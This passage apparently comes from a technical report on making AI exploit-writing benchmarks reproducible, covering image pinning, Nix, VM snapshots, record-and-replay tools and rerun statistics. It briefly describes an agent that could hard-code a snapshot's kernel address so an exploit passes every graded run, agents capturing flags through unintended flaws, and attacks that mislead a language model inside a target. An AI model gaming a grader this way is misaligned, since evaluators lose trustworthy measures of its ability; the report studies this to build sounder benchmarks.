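Requesting a base image by its content hash returns either that exact image or an error. But the base image is only the starting point, and the build then installs more packages. *Who's reproducing the reproducible images* (2026), a talk at the open-source software conference FOSDEM, warns that Debian's ordinary server can change those packages at any time. It recommends Debian's archive of past packages, which lets a build request packages as they stood on a given date.

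Builders set the build date with the variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, whose value build tools write in place of the current time. BuildKit, Docker's build engine, uses it for the image's creation time. But according to Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH*, the variable doesn't make Debian's installer fetch old packages, and it changes the dates of files inside the image only if the builder turns on another option.

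*Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026), from Dangerzone, a project that makes suspicious documents safe to open, describes two builds that used the same fixed date but had different installation logs because the clock inside the container ran normally. The image's C compiler had also come from Debian's ordinary server, so a later rebuild could have installed a different compiler even with the same fixed date.

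Pinning one package doesn't pin the packages it needs. In Solarin's example, two builds are identical after a few changes, including naming the base image by hash, fixing the date and pinning an exact version of the web library Flask. But Flask needs several other libraries and accepts a range of versions of each. The example doesn't pin those libraries, so a later rebuild could install newer versions.

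ExploitBench also depends on an input that its dates don't protect, the fixed version of V8. Its build script compiles the vulnerable version from source but downloads the fixed one prebuilt. If that download disappears, a rebuild will have no fixed version to compare with the vulnerable one.

### Checking the claims about other benchmarks

In their comparison of benchmarks, Lee and Brumley describe ExploitBench's builds as "bit-identical", list CyberGym's dependencies as unpinned, and say that ExploitGym installs packages from live servers.

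The first claim is stronger than the one in the paper's text, which is only that rebuilds will use the same dependencies to the nearest day. Dangerzone's logs show that the same packages can produce different bytes. Matching hashes from two independent builds would support the stronger claim. The weaker claim is probably enough for stable verdicts, because a different timestamp in a log rarely affects an exploit.

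Lee and Brumley's claim about CyberGym is mostly wrong. Most of its tasks come from ARVO, where Mei and colleagues restore the version of each source component that matches the bug. They also do this while searching for the commit that fixed the bug, pairing each version of the main program they test with the newest compatible dependencies that existed at the time. The claim may still be right about some system packages, or about the tasks that didn't come from ARVO.

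The claim about *ExploitGym* is harder to judge. Recompiling its ordinary programs meant dealing with missing dependencies, incompatible compilers and leftover files from old builds. Drift clearly caused trouble, but that doesn't show where the finished build scripts get packages. The package source matters only when someone rebuilds an image instead of downloading it.

### What an image leaves out

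Even a perfectly pinned image runs on a machine that its builders may not control:

| Outside the image | How it can change a verdict |
|---|---|
| Host kernel | A kernel update changes how memory addresses are randomized, and AddressSanitizer starts to crash |
| Processor type | A library picks a different memory-copying routine, so an invalid copy has a different effect |
| Number of cores | Threads run in a different order, and the kernel divides its free memory differently |
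| Outside services | A server that the target contacts changes its replies or shuts down |

A virtual machine can fix the kernel and the number of cores, but not the speed of the physical processor or the host's other workloads.

In *Evaluation of Vulnerability Reproducibility in Container-Based Cyber Range*, Nakata and Otsuka (2020) tested how much is lost by using containers instead of virtual machines. They ran four scanning tools and 21 attacks against the same deliberately vulnerable systems in both. The scan results agreed 99.3% of the time, and every attack worked in both. Some early differences came from services that had not started in the containers.

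This is good evidence that containers suit ordinary web and server vulnerabilities. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because the 99.3% figure comes from comparing scanner findings, not success rates over many runs. Nakata and Otsuka also exclude attacks on the kernel. When they used up a virtual machine's memory, only that machine slowed down, but when they did the same in a container, the whole host slowed down. An exploit that exhausts memory in a container could therefore disturb the verification of other exploits on that host.

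Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentXploit*, list what still varies after careful pinning. Their benchmark has 72 vulnerabilities in 12 open-source AI-agent projects. For each task they pin the vulnerable version, its dependencies, the attacker's and target's containers, the interface between them, the time limit and the verifier. Three sources of variation remain:

- Companies can change the language models that they host.
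- Delays in the infrastructure affect running times.
- Other people's packages and services can become unavailable.

The first usually affects the agent that writes the exploit. But some attacks in this benchmark work by misleading a language model inside the target. If a company hosts that model and updates it, the same exploit could fail against the same container.

The third weakens Liang and colleagues' claim that their release allows "exact reconstruction of task environments", which is true only while the packages remain available or someone keeps copies. They expect repeated experiments to match in the agents' success rates, but not in each step the agents take.

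### Storing images or keeping recipes

A stored image avoids the risk of a rebuild but takes up space. An ExploitBench image is about 80 GB uncompressed, so all 41 would take about 3.3 TB, or less if they share files. ARVO's 12,276 images would need almost a petabyte at that size, though most of its programs are much smaller than V8.

Stored images also disappear. More than half of the published images in Malka and colleagues' Docker study were gone within two years. According to some of the literature they reviewed, Docker Hub, the main public store, deletes images that nobody downloads. Stored images are also hard to inspect or modify, and usually run on only one type of processor.

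A build recipe takes little space and lets researchers change and recompile the program. An older collection, OSS-Fuzz-OSV, instead stores binaries built soon after each bug was found. These can still crash on the original input, but many of the programs are difficult to recompile. Google is now integrating ARVO into OSS-Fuzz, which should make rebuilding part of the service that finds the bugs.

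The usual weakness of recipes is drift, and a functional package manager is designed to prevent it. The best known are Nix and Guix. Nix works like this:

1. A package's recipe lists its source code, build tools and libraries, and gives a hash for each download.
2. Nix turns the recipe into exact build instructions, which identify every input by hash.
3. It builds the package in a sandbox that contains only those inputs.
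4. It stores the result under a name that includes a hash of the inputs, so different versions of a library can exist side by side.

If a library changes, its hash changes too, and so does the name of every package built from it. This makes any update visible, whereas a build from a Dockerfile can include an updated library without anyone noticing.

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2024), in *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time*, tested whether old build environments can be recreated, using 200 versions of Nix's package collection from 2017 to 2023. They recreated the build environments of about 7 million packages, and 99.99% matched the originals. They then rebuilt the packages in the oldest version, and 14,452 of the 14,461 that had built in 2017 still built.

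The nine failures show what the sandbox did not isolate. Three builds rejected the newer kernel or operating system, one failed a test that was probably flaky, and one used an expired certificate. The other four seem to have relied on something that newer versions of Nix keep out of the sandbox.

This is far better than the 72% of Docker builds that still worked after two years, but the comparison favors Nix. The researchers downloaded each package's dependencies and source code from Nix's own store, so a package could still build even if one of its dependencies no longer compiled. Nix's success therefore depended on stored files as well as build recipes. The researchers also didn't check that the new files were identical to the old ones.

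An exploit benchmark could use Nix in the same way, but someone would have to write Nix recipes for targets that now use Docker. Nix also sometimes blocks packages with known security problems. An exploit benchmark needs those packages, so its builders would have to override the block.

### Snapshots and repeated layouts

A virtual machine snapshot saves memory and processor state as well as files, so a test can start from a running system without waiting for it to boot. Restoring the snapshot also removes traces of earlier attempts, such as a damaged kernel heap.

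Every copy restored from a snapshot starts with the same memory layout, including the kernel's address, which Linux chooses at random during boot. An agent could find that address and hard-code it in an exploit, which would then pass every run. After a fresh boot, the kernel could be at any of about 500 positions, and the exploit would almost always fail.

This matters a lot for exploits that must take control, and less for K-REPRO, which starts from snapshots but requires only a kernel crash. Recent Linux kernels can refresh their random number generator when a snapshot is restored, but doing so doesn't move the kernel or rearrange objects already in memory.

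A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information the reruns provide. Let ρ be the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from the layout saved in the snapshot. Then n reruns from one snapshot are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs.

| Share of variation due to layout (ρ) | 10 reruns are worth | 100 reruns are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
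| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the memory layout saved in a snapshot fully determines the outcome, ten passes or ten failures from that snapshot provide only one independent observation. Ten failures in independent runs would put an upper limit of 26% on the exploit's pass probability p, with 95% confidence, but ten failures from one snapshot only limit it to 95%. If the correlation ρ between reruns from the same snapshot is 0.5, no number of them gives more information about p than two independent runs.

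The remedy is to boot the machine afresh for some runs, or to take several snapshots, each after a separate boot. Ten snapshots with one run each count as ten independent runs, whatever the value of ρ. An agent could still use a single snapshot while developing an exploit, when speed and a stable layout help, as long as the final grading uses new snapshots.

Snapshots also save the clock, so a restored machine that keeps its old time may accept expired login tokens.

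### Recording a run or controlling it

A snapshot doesn't control thread timing after the restart. Record-and-replay tools do, by saving enough information about one run to repeat it exactly. A well-known example is rr, a Linux debugging tool that began at Mozilla:

1. It runs the program's threads one at a time and records when it switches between them.
2. It records everything the program receives from outside, including the time, random numbers and network data.
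3. During replay, it supplies the same data and switches threads at the same instructions, which it locates with the processor's built-in event counters.

A program replayed with rr has the same memory addresses as in the recorded run. In tests its developers published in 2017, rr recorded most programs in less than twice their normal running time, but a software build that normally used several cores took almost eight times as long.

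A deterministic container makes a program's runs repeatable without recording them. DetTrace, a research system from 2020, makes a program's behavior depend only on its starting files. It replaces the real clock with an artificial one and random numbers with a predictable sequence, and it runs threads in a fixed order. In its developers' tests, it slowed software builds, which make many requests to the kernel, by a factor of about 3.5 on average, but slowed a genetics program that mostly calculates by under 2%. Hermit, a later tool from Meta, works similarly and can also run threads in different orders, each chosen by a seed.

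These tools have limits that matter for exploits:

- **The kernel.** They control ordinary programs, not the kernel underneath. QEMU, a common virtual machine program, can replay a whole machine, but only by simulating the processor in software. *ExploitGym*'s kernel tasks run QEMU in a much faster mode that uses the real processor directly.
- **Outside servers.** An rr recording includes the replies that the program received, but DetTrace doesn't support ordinary network connections, and Hermit can't control what an outside server sends.
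- **Simultaneous threads.** A tool that runs one thread at a time can miss a bug that needs two cores to access memory at almost the same instant.
- **Damaged memory.** rr keeps some of its own code and data inside the recorded program, so an exploit that corrupts memory could break the recording.
- **Time limits.** A run that normally takes 20 seconds would take 70 at DetTrace's average slowdown for software builds, which is over ExploitBench's 60-second limit.

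Replay is most useful as evidence after a pass, because a reviewer can step through the recorded run and check that the exploit triggered the intended bug. Replaying it repeatedly gives no new information about p, since every replay is of the same run. Among the systems covered earlier, REINS comes closest to providing this evidence because it saves the thread order that caused a crash.

A verifier can estimate p under deterministic execution by varying the seed. Suppose an exploit passes with 30 of 200 seeds. Its estimated pass rate is then 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 21%. Anyone can repeat a pass or failure by using the same seed. If the verifier used only one seed, it would get the same verdict on every run, but for about 85% of seeds that verdict would be a failure. The 15% depends on how the tool chooses thread orders, so the rate under Linux's normal scheduler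 could be very different.

### Repeatable verdicts and real systems

A frozen environment gives repeatable verdicts, but they may not apply to the systems people use. *ExploitGym* notes that a different kernel version or setting can change the kernel's behavior so much that an exploit has to be adapted to each build. Similarly, GPT-5.4 turned a V8 bug into a working exploit with address randomization and V8's sandboxes switched off, but it failed after the researchers switched these protections back on, which is how most people run Chrome.

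Builders can keep results repeatable and learn more about real systems by pinning several environments. For example, an exploit might succeed in 20 of 20 runs in the original environment, 19 of 20 with a newer kernel and none with a newer library. This would show that the exploit depends on the library version, and other researchers could repeat the comparison.

Each new environment needs a check that the bug is still there. To test whether their system relied on familiar names in the code, Liang and colleagues renamed functions, removed comments and moved files. They then required each altered program to start and the known exploit to give its original result. Without that check, a broken program could look like a failure by the agent.

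A frozen target may also become easier over time, as people publish more flaws in its old software. In *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended vulnerability for only 120 of them. *ExploitGym* mentions that agents may already know of flaws in older versions, but in the individual runs it reviewed, the agent had more often discovered a more powerful flaw near the intended one. The share of the other 90 flags explained by the software's age is therefore unknown. Scores on a benchmark that counted only flags could still rise as more old flaws became public.

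### Pinning and security updates

Pinning prevents security updates along with other changes. Dangerzone's developer documentation warns that its container image is "frozen in time", so a rebuild gets no security fixes until someone changes the pinned versions. The project keeps the pinned values, including the hash of the Debian image and the date of the package archive, in one file. An update is then a deliberate change that developers can test.

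Malka and colleagues found conflicting advice on pinning in the Docker literature. Some authors recommend naming a base image by its hash, and others prefer a tag that keeps receiving updates. Some suggest pinning everything and using a tool that regularly proposes newer versions.

An exploit benchmark has to keep its target vulnerable, but the verifier and the host computer should receive security fixes, especially because they run code written to attack software. ExploitBench makes this easier by putting the server that handles submissions in the top layer of each image, so its developers can update the server without recompiling V8.

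The host kernel is the hardest part to pin because an outdated kernel might let an exploit escape from its container, but an update can change the verdicts. When the exact kernel matters, builders can keep the old one inside a virtual machine and still update the host. After each host update, they can rerun the reference exploits to check that pass rates haven't changed.
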